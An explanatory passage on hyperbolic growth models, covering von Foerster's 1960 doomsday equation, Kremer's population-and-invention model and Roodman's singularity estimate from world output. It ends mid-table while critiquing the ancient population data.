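# Does population-driven research growth predict a technological singularity?

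## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and singularities

Population-driven growth is the idea that a larger population makes more discoveries, and discoveries that raise output allow a larger population to live. This feedback can make growth speed up over time. In some mathematical versions, it speeds up so sharply that population becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The best-known of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, comes from a 1960 *Science* paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

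The three had collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a curve to them. The curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction is, near enough, the number of years left until late 2026. With a thousand years to go the formula gives about 190 million people, with a hundred to go 1.9 billion, and with ten to go 18 billion. It matched the old estimates to within about 7% on average, which is good for data of that quality. The authors also worked out that Napoleon, using only the population figures available in his day, could have found the same date to within 30 years.

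The formula gives more than 26 billion people for the start of 2020, when the recorded population was about 7.8 billion. The predicted date has now passed, and the world population is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday, there were still slightly more people than it predicted. By the end of the century, growth had fallen below the rate the formula required. At the start of the 2000s, population was growing at roughly 1.2% a year, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, but the formula required about 3.7%. The population then quickly fell behind the formula's predictions.

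Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster meant it partly as a demonstration of how past data mislead when a system can regulate itself. It would therefore be unfair to treat the paper as just a failed forecast. The fit had an error of five and a half years either way, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not allow for this, but von Foerster argues in the paper's closing pages for cutting family size to just above two children and proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady.

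### The growth law

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria with unlimited food, whose colony doubles every few hours however large it already is. Something that grows exponentially at 2% a year doubles every 35 years. It can become enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

The 1960 formula follows from a different rule, in which the growth rate depends on size. Writing y for whatever is growing, the general law is

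dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount added per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent B sets how strongly the percentage rate depends on size. If B is 0, the rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This is hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, and the 1960 fit is very close to it, with B = 1.01.

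Any B above 0 produces a singularity if the law holds forever. To see why, look at y^(−B), which for B = 1 is simply 1/y. Under the growth law this quantity falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. Something that starts above zero and loses a fixed amount each year must reach zero, and when y^(−B) reaches zero, y is infinite. From a starting size y0 the wait is

T = 1/(s·B·y0^B)

The term s·y0^B is the initial growth rate, so the wait equals 1/(B × the initial growth rate). As a check, the 1960 formula gives a growth rate of 1.48% a year at the start of 1960, so the wait is 1/(1.01 × 0.0148), or about 67 years, which puts the singularity in late 2026. A plot of 1/y against time provides a simple visual test for hyperbolic growth, which appears as a straight line falling to zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted modern population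 data this way and found such a line between about 1800 and 2000. The line would reach zero in 2030, but the later points bend away from it.

The effect of B is easier to see in doubling times than in the formula. Each time y doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. At B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example in which a population of 100 million in the year 1 takes a thousand years to double. It reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. Because the intervals keep halving, infinitely many of them fit inside two thousand years, and the population becomes infinite by about the year 2000.

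With a smaller B, the doubling times shrink more slowly, but each is still a constant fraction of the one before, so their sum is finite. All the doublings together take 1/(1 − 2^(−B)) times as long as the first. If the first takes 100 years, the arithmetic is as follows.

| B | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 10 weeks | 200 years |
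| 0.55 | 68 years | 47 years | 3 years | about 320 years |
| 0.1 | 93 years | 87 years | 54 years | about 1,500 years |
| 0 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years | never ends |

The total time is therefore 2 times the first doubling time at B = 1, about 3.2 times at B = 0.55 and about 15 times at B = 0.1. At B = 0.1, ten doublings make the quantity about a thousand times larger, but the doubling time only falls from 100 years for the first to 54 for the tenth. Anyone living through this with imperfect records would have trouble telling it from exponential growth, even though mathematically it ends in a singularity, as hyperbolic growth does.

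Small changes in B therefore change the date a lot. If von Foerster and his colleagues had kept their growth rate for 1960 but found a B of 0.55, their doomsday would have fallen around 2083. With a B of 0.1, it would have fallen in the 2630s.

Growth with B below 1 is called sub-hyperbolic. It still reaches a singularity if B is between 0 and 1, though less abruptly, but never does if B is 0 or below. When B is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. This includes all growth with B above 0, as well as some other growth laws that never reach a singularity.

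Writers use these words loosely. Slate Star Codex uses "hyperbolic" for any feedback that runs to infinity, and "sub-hyperbolic" for the steady growth that came after. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply the same growth law to the quality of AI software and call the growth hyperbolic, though their illustrative exponent is 0.39. With that exponent, if the first doubling takes four and a half months, the software's quality becomes infinite after 19 months. They do not offer this as a forecast.

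No one could observe a singularity, which is a date at which a model's quantity becomes infinite. No population or economy can be infinite, so the model has to fail before then. At B = 1, each doubling takes half of the time remaining, so by 2007, with about 20 years to go, the 1960 formula required the population to double in ten years. Children do not grow up and have children of their own that fast, so the formula was bound to fail by then whatever happened to birth rates. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, remarks that early fits of this kind became infamous as warnings against taking a model too literally. The acceleration before the formula failed could still have been real.

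### Output, inputs and ideas

The growth law describes how population grows, but not why. In 1960, the usual assumption about animal populations was that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that for people, growth per head might instead rise with numbers, because a larger group of people who can communicate forms a stronger coalition against nature. They did not explain how this would raise growth. Slate Star Codex's gloss on their paper is that each extra person is an extra chance of an invention. The economic form of this idea comes from a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993.

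Output is everything an economy produces in a year. Hanson calls the world's output world product, meaning the market value of all goods and services. Economists explain output by its inputs, or factors of production. Labour is the work people do. Capital is what people have made to produce other things, such as ploughs, barns and computers. Land means whatever nature supplies in a more or less fixed amount. Technology, written A, is the stock of ideas that determines how much output a given set of inputs yields.

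Capital, labour and land grow in different ways. An economy with more output can invest some of it in more capital. It can also feed more people, which increases the labour supply if people choose to have more children or if more children survive. It can add little or no land.

An input that fails to keep up drags on the others, because each input on its own runs into diminishing returns. Put a second worker on a one-worker field and the harvest goes up, but it doesn't double; a third worker adds less again. A second plough in the hands of the same ploughman adds very little. For a farming economy in which land and labour are the only inputs that matter, a common way to write this is

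Y = A · R^f · L^(1−f)

where Y is output, R is land, L is labour, and f is the fixed-factor share, the weight in production of inputs that do not grow with output. Suppose f is one third. Doubling the number of workers on the same land then raises output by 59%, and each worker ends up with about a fifth less than before. For the doubled population to live as well as the old one did, A has to rise by 26%. If technology stood still, this drag would bring population growth to a halt once people were down to what they needed to survive.

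Ideas escape the drag because everyone can use the same idea at once. Only one ploughman can use a plough at a time, but ten million farmers can use its design as easily as ten can, without leaving less of it for each other. Economists call such goods nonrival.

If a country wanted to double its harvest and could find a second territory exactly like the first, it would need to duplicate its fields, workers and ploughs, but it would not need to invent the plough again. Doubling the ordinary inputs is therefore enough to double output, and doubling ideas as well more than doubles it. A discovery is also worth more in a larger country. A technique that raises every farmer's yield by 1% adds a hundred times as much grain in a country of a hundred million farmers as in a country of one million, though it may well have cost the same to find.

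This is why a growing population could in principle raise its own growth rate. More people put more pressure on the land, which lowers B. They also include more potential inventors, whose ideas can each spread to the whole population with little extra effort, which raises B. Logic alone cannot determine which effect is larger. The balance also depends on whether ideas reach people. Von Foerster and his colleagues acknowledged this when they ran their formula backwards. It put the time when there was a single human being at about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and they attributed such absurdities to the absence, in the distant past, of the kind of communicating humanity they had assumed.

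### Two questions

Whether population-driven research predicts a singularity depends on whether it caused growth to accelerate in the past and whether the same mechanism still operates.

A hyperbola can closely fit two thousand years of population figures for reasons that have little to do with inventors, so a good fit does not establish that population-driven research caused the growth. Hanson instead fits the long record of world product with a few separate exponential phases. Evidence for the mechanism has to show that larger populations made more discoveries and that those discoveries led to further population growth.

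The missed date does not settle the second question. Growth accelerates through a loop in which people produce ideas and ideas raise output, which supports more people, and the acceleration stops if either the link from people to ideas or the link from ideas back to people fails. Slate Star Codex answers yes to the first question and places the break around 1960, in the link from output to people, when richer societies stopped turning their extra output into extra children. The link from people to ideas may have survived. If it has, the fate of the singularity depends on whether anything other than a growing population can turn extra output into more research.

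## How population drove invention when most people lived at subsistence

In a Malthusian economy, extra output leads to more people, so income per person stays near subsistence. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. The economist Michael Kremer combined this idea with a theory of invention in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The combination gives a growth law with B = 1, which is very nearly the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted.

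### The model

Kremer treats the world as a single farming economy with a fixed amount of land. If that amount is 1, the earlier formula for a farming economy becomes Y = A·L^(1−f), with L now the number of people. Dividing by L gives income per person:

y = A / L^f

He then assumes that births just balance deaths at one particular income, ȳ. Above it the population grows and below it the population shrinks, so numbers settle where income equals ȳ:

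L = (A/ȳ)^(1/f)

Kremer sets land's share, f, at about one third. He considers this high because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. With f at one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people, and a doubling of technology supports eight times as many. Income per person returns to its original level. That level can be above the bare minimum for survival, and it can differ between countries that encourage large families and countries that do not.

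The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so a population ten times as large produces ten times as many inventions a year. Since everyone can use each invention, technology grows at the rate g·L, where g is research productivity per person. Population depends on technology raised to the power 1/f, so its percentage growth rate is 1/f times that of technology:

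growth rate of L = (1/f) × growth rate of A = (g/f) × L

This is the growth law with s = g/f and B = 1. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) illustrates it with a world that grows from 10 million people to 100 million. The larger world has ten times as many potential inventors, so its percentage growth rate is ten times as high. That rate applies to ten times as many people, so the population gains a hundred times as many people each year.

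Populations cannot adjust instantly, so a fuller version of Kremer's model limits how fast they can grow. In this version, income rises slowly above subsistence as invention accelerates. Kremer uses it to explain why population growth eventually falls, but the simple version is a close approximation for most of history.

Both halves of the model had precedents. In the same year as the doomsday paper, Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, argued that if a fixed share of people are born geniuses (he used 0.05% as an illustration), a growing population will contain more of them. He assumed that society would educate the additional children as well as the others. The economist Julian Simon made a similar case in books published in 1977 and 1981. Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that necessity drove farmers to adopt new methods when their numbers outgrew what the old ones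 could feed. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with Malthus's and obtained accelerating population growth.

Kremer kept the structure of Lee's model but replaced Boserup's idea that hardship drives invention with Kuznets and Simon's idea that more people means more inventors. He did so because incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, whereas rising incomes should have slowed invention if hardship drove it. Boserup's pressure on land also depends on the number of people per field, while the supply of inventors depends on the total population.

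### When ideas get harder to find

Invention need not be exactly proportional to population. Suppose that 1% more research effort raises the rate of discovery by λ percent, and that each 1% rise in technology lowers research productivity by β percent. The growth rate of technology is then

growth rate of A = g · L^λ / A^β

λ could be above or below 1. Kuznets expected increasing returns, which would put λ above 1, because discoveries in chemistry help physicists and because "creative effort flourishes in a dense intellectual atmosphere". He called the whole argument "venturesome", though. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that people alive at the same time may waste effort by solving the same problem twice, which would put λ below 1. He suspects that collaboration matters more in small populations and duplication matters more in large ones.

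The effect on population growth follows by substitution. At subsistence, A equals ȳ·L^f, so A^β rises in proportion to L^(fβ). Putting this into the research equation, and remembering that population grows 1/f times as fast as technology, gives

growth rate of L = s · L^(λ − fβ)

The growth exponent in a Malthusian economy is therefore

B = λ − fβ

Land's share, f, appears in the formula because it determines how much technology must improve before the population can double. When f is one third, the required improvement is 26%. If β is 1, research becomes harder by the same factor, 1.26, while the number of researchers doubles. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.26, or about 1.59, which is 2 to the power two thirds. Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because a small gain in technology brings a large gain in researchers.

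Kremer writes the same result as ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α), where ψ is λ. His α is labour's share, so 1 − α is f. His φ is the exponent on existing technology in the equation for new technology, so 1 − φ is β.

| λ | β | f | B | Effect on the growth rate of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | × 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | × 1.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.9 | × 1.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 | × 2 |
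| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | none |

The top row shows the simple model. In the second row, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The third row keeps that change, but capital also grows with output, leaving land a share of only a tenth.

The fourth row is Kremer's attempt to fit ancient and modern growth with one pair of values for λ and β. He assumes that modern technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1%. These rates are steady only if the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ × 1% must equal β × 2%. Requiring B to be 1 in the Malthusian past then gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

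There is no acceleration in the bottom row. Kremer's β of 0.6 is far from that case, but Kuruc reports that later evidence favours a β above 1. Garfinkel (2020) found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may stop producing hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is based on more recent data.

### Population and its growth rate since one million BC

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population, which he divided into 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. He began with *Homo erectus*, reasoning that the model should fit a species that made tools. He compared the population at the start of each period with the average growth rate over that period, and fitted a straight line to the points. The simple model predicts a line that slopes upwards from the origin, whereas the line would be flat and above zero if technology had improved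 at a pace unrelated to population.

Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points higher a year, with a standard error of 0.03, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. A world of 100 million people would therefore grow by about 0.05% a year, and a world of a billion by about 0.5%. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting in 200 BC instead barely changed the slope. Giving more weight to longer periods, over which chance events average out, lowered the slope only slightly, to 0.50, but the line then accounted for 62% of the variation. Population series from three other scholars gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

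Kremer estimated the exponent B from the data and got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he ended the sample in 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution because quite different exponents fit almost equally well.

Random errors in the population figures would have made the relationship harder to find. If a historian undercounts the population in the year 1000, it looks too small and its growth over the next century looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Errors that are all in the same direction are a greater threat to the result, which depends heavily on how reliable the ancient figures are.

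It also seems odd to count people in Hawaii, Tasmania and Central Asia as one pool of inventors in the year 1, when they were not exchanging ideas. Korotayev and Malkov agree, but reply that most people lived in a connected zone that began in West Asia around 10,000 BC. Cereals, cattle, the plough and the wheel spread through this zone, and ironworking crossed it within a few centuries. On Kremer's figures, Africa, Asia and Europe held about 97% of humanity in 1500. The few thousand Tasmanians outside the network made almost no difference to the world total.

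The regression also doesn't show whether population contributed to the acceleration. If population has no effect on invention (λ = 0) but each advance makes the next one much easier (β = −3), then B = 0 − (1/3)(−3) = 1, and the population follows exactly the same hyperbola. Kremer rejected this alternative because it implies that when technology doubles, its growth rate rises eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. The alternative could still hold if β was strongly negative until recently and then changed, but he thought this less plausible than a theory in which research takes human effort.

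### The regions that the sea cut off

To separate the effect of population from that of time, Kremer compared regions that had different numbers of people and little contact with one another. The end of the last ice age created such regions around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If people everywhere began with similar tools and lived at similar densities, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

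By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions' levels of technology matched their order of size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and the Aztec and Mayan calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but according to Kremer they lacked several things the mainlanders had, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles and a way of making fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size and technology were unrelated, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

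Boserup's theory does not predict this ranking, because regions that start with the same population density start with the same pressure on land, whatever their size.

Kremer also chose the value of g/f that gives the correct population density for the Old World in 1500, then used it to calculate the expected density of each region in that year.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density in the model |
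|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

In these figures, Australia has more than a hundred times Tasmania's land but about the same population density, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's land and well over a hundred times its density. The model fits this pattern well because almost all hyperbolic growth comes late. Tasmania began with perhaps 2,000 people, too few for the model to predict noticeable progress in 11,500 years.

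The fit is poor elsewhere. The Americas had more than six times the density that the model predicts. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed each additional billion people to add 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, over six times the slope he had found in the world data. With that slope, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached a singularity in about 1573. By his own figures, world population grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. He could narrow the gap by starting with more people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the Americas' predicted density to about 0.2. The ranking therefore supports his theory, but the numbers do not confirm that B is exactly 1.

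### Other causes of the same pattern

At odds of 1 in 120, luck is unlikely to explain the ranking, but the cause could be population or something else that increases with land area. A continent of 84 million square kilometres also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. In a preliminary paper, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) argues that Eurasia's lead over the Americas may owe more to such advantages than to its population. He proposes comparing the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa, since both run north to south across the equator, had few animals suitable for farming, and developed farming independently.

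Birchenall argues that after farming began, Africa had a larger and faster-growing population than the Americas, yet fewer cities. Teotihuacán, in what is now Mexico, was among the ten largest cities in the world in the year 400. He also argues that Africa had the most people before farming began, although farming started there last. His evidence is genetic diversity, which tends to be greater in populations that were large in the past. But genetic diversity also reflects how old a population is, as he acknowledges. Cities are also only one measure of technology, and Africans south of the Sahara were smelting iron long before 1500, while nobody in the Americas was.

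Climate complicates the Australian case. Kremer's calculation assumes that every region started with the same population density, but *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* estimates from radiocarbon dates that people were using only about 48% of the continent 10,000 years ago, after a changing climate had kept their numbers low. Kremer notes that more than half of Australia is desert. Dry land can keep a population small and give it little reason to farm, which would produce the same pattern as a shortage of inventors.

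Tasmania is the best-known example of a small population falling behind. Some archaeologists go further, arguing that Tasmanians lost skills because too few experts remained for others to copy. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that skills were lost. Bone points are the only tool that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making things that required more skill, including seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters. This undermines the claim that they lost skills but matters less for Kremer's test, which only requires that they progressed more slowly than people on the mainland.

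Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of small-scale societies that compared population with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of tools or culture. Only two found that population mattered. Four of the others found a link only with environmental risk, such as the risk of starvation after a failed hunt. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), one of the two favourable studies, was written by some of the same researchers as the review. It compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that the larger ones had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Vaesen and colleagues object that larger societies also have more specialists, which might explain the result. That would be a problem for theories about copying from experts, but not for Kuznets, who had counted specialisation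 among the ways a larger population adds to knowledge.

Laboratory evidence is mixed in a similar way. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, possibly because the extra designs overloaded their memory. The experiment varied how many examples each learner saw, whereas Kremer's model depends on how many people are trying to invent something. In that model, a good design needs to succeed only once before others can copy it.

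These studies share the difficulty that groups also get ideas from outsiders. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), which concerns northern South America, uses the "effective population", meaning the people who exchange ideas. A village of 300 on a trade route may have a larger effective population than an isolated island of 3,000. A larger effective population can produce more inventions because more people contribute, which corresponds to a λ of 1, and because each person has more ideas to combine, which pushes λ higher. According to the paper, these effects are hard to separate from those of climate.

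#### New land and old techniques

Population can also grow without any invention at all. If the amount of farmed land, R, is free to change, the subsistence population becomes

L = R · (A/ȳ)^(1/f)

so 1% more land of the same quality supports 1% more people with the same technology. Garfinkel, after some reading in the history of agriculture, concluded that Kremer's model probably overstates how much of premodern growth came from innovation. Kremer found a hint of this in his own results. In one version of the regression, growth before 200 BC was faster than population alone would account for, and he suggested that people settling new land might be the reason.

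The spread of an old technique can look like hyperbolic growth for a while. In a world with four million foragers, whose numbers are constant, and one million farmers, whose numbers grow by 0.1% a year as they clear new fields, the total population grows by 0.02% a year. After 2,300 years there are ten million farmers, and the total population of 14 million is growing by 0.07% a year. Population has nearly tripled and its growth rate has risen three and a half times, although nobody has invented anything in that time. The growth rate can never exceed 0.1%, so one such episode cannot explain an acceleration that continues for ten thousand years. A series of them might, as irrigation, the iron plough and American crops each spread in turn. Somebody still had to invent or domesticate each of these, but the timing of growth would depend on how fast they spread as well as on how many inventors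 there were.

#### Institutions

The model has no governments, property rights, schools or religions. In 1750 China had about 225 million people and Europe about 140 million, but industrialisation began in Europe. Kremer offers two explanations for cases like this. Countries in contact can use each other's inventions, so a country's own population says little about its technology. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use foreign inventions. Poverty may also make people less inventive. A sudden rise in population, say from a change in customs, would lower income and might reduce total invention. With f at one third, this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. When population grows because technology has improved, income does not fall.

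Kremer includes institutions in g, research productivity per person. He accepts that differences in g may matter more than differences in population over a few centuries or between countries. Over very long periods, he expects differences in g to average out, provided they are independent of population. But they may not be independent, because large, dense populations were more likely to develop states, writing and markets. If these helped people to invent things, some of the effect that Kremer attributes to the number of inventors came through institutions. Population would still be the underlying cause, but adding people without the institutions would produce much less invention.

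#### How much a simple model can leave out

Kremer allows that other theories could explain the data, but he finds it remarkable that "an extremely stylized model", built from the idea that everyone can use an invention at once, describes such a long period so well. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, defend this kind of simplification with an example from engineering. When a material under stress is about to break, thousands of tiny cracks inside it give off sound. Engineers learn little about when the material will fail by studying each crack, and they do better by adding all the sounds together. Similarly, a model of world population could ignore individual wars, crops and kings and still follow the trend.

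This is a good reason to use totals when tracing or extending a trend, but it does not show what caused the trend. Omitted influences cancel out only if they raise growth at some times and lower it at others. Wars and epidemics largely fit this pattern. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests pulled growth far below Kremer's line, and it later recovered. But the spread of farming pushed growth in one direction for most of ten thousand years. The population was also rising during that time, so population figures alone cannot separate the effect of farming from that of a growing number of inventors.

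## What ten thousand years of data show about acceleration

If Kremer was right, growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. He tested this on population data. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead fitted the growth law to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He thought output was a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. He found a growth exponent of about 0.55, which puts the singularity around 2047.

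### World output since 10,000 BC

Nobody measured world output in the Stone Age, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BC, he used an estimate of 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economist Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence income. The total for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

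Income per person changed little for most of this time. Maddison estimated it at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, it rose by about 40%, while population rose roughly a hundredfold. Changes in the early output figures therefore almost entirely reflect changes in population, so they are only as reliable as the population estimates.

For dates with a population estimate but no income estimate, Roodman assumed that incomes rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer. This error is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the population estimates.

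### Shocks that carry over

The growth law on its own gives one smooth path, with no plagues or wars. Roodman added two terms to it. Put informally, his model is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output and δ is a constant drift, which can be negative if a society loses knowledge or its tools wear out. A new shock arrives at every moment.

The shocks belong inside the growth process because their effects last. If a plague cuts output by a tenth, the economy is smaller the next year, so under the growth law it also grows more slowly, which changes all of its later history. Kremer's regression added one random error to the average growth rate over each interval, regardless of its length, which leaves out how an early shock affects the growth that follows it. The omission matters because the intervals are so uneven, with 5,000 years between the first two dates in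 Roodman's series and nine years between the last two. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories in which he knew the true B, his method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of the same work, Roodman (2020) says he also hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible but not inevitable. But starting from 2019 output, the fitted model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite.

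Randomness makes a large difference to the date. When Roodman ran the model forward from 10,000 BC, half of the simulated histories reached infinity by 1527. One of the first twenty did so before 3000 BC, and he imagines that somebody in that history invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. Others had still not reached infinity by the year 5000.

### The estimate and its failures

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is far from both 0 and 1. At 0.55, each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by about 46%. The model's median year for the singularity is 2047, give or take 16 years. That margin describes how precisely the data determine the median if the model is right.

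| Data | B | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from one million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from one million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The top four rows and the last use one figure per decade after 1950. Roodman preferred this because yearly figures include short-lived booms and slumps. He also preferred to leave out the time before language. When fitted to output since one million BC, with yearly modern figures, the model gives humans of that time a 98% chance of never taking off.

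The second and third rows test the result against only one kind of data error. Roodman raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, so the shape of the early curve hardly changed. The test does not cover an error at a single date, such as the year 1, which would bend the curve.

The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this is weak evidence for the model because Roodman fitted it to that same series. As a harder test, he refitted it using only the data before each date and compared its prediction with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though those predictions used data up to the previous date. If the model were right, the chance of three given dates all being that high would be one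 in a thousand. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the predictions four times in a row. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

The size of the recent error can be calculated from the wait until the singularity, which is 1/(B × the growth rate). With a B of 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 would require the economy to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. The model estimates the growth rate from the size of the economy and gives little weight to recent growth. Starting from 3.7% with the same B moves the singularity to about 2068.

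The projected date of the singularity also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median year was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Most of the population figures before 1500 go back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Kremer and Roodman both used it for 10,000 BC onwards. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison also relied on it heavily for the years before 1500. Agreement between these series is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

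McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about their methods, joking that they had not pulled their figures out of the sky, or at least "not often". *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how they arrived at the figures in their book. For Burma, their quantitative evidence began with a count of houses in 1783, but their estimates go back to 400 BC. They wrote that there was almost nothing on which to base a figure for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures anyway. In their estimates, more than a third of the countries grew by exactly the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

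McEvedy and Jones's world total for the year 1 is a particular problem. They defended it partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected to see. Guinnane adds that they seem to have wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. Anyone who uses their figures to study the shape of population growth will partly recover the shape McEvedy and Jones expected.

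This also weakens a check that seems to favour one continuous law. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated different stretches of the record separately. Growth from the year 0 to 500 pointed to infinity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 to about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 to the late twentieth century. These dates are close together for extrapolations over such long periods. But if the compilers filled the gaps in their evidence with a smooth curve, the separate stretches would tend to agree whatever had happened.

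#### An error of one and a half times

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph. He concluded that there is very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the modern era, and that a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well.

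The premodern acceleration can appear or disappear depending on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's data have about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how growth before and after the year 1 changes if the estimate for that year is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1500 |
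|---|---|---|
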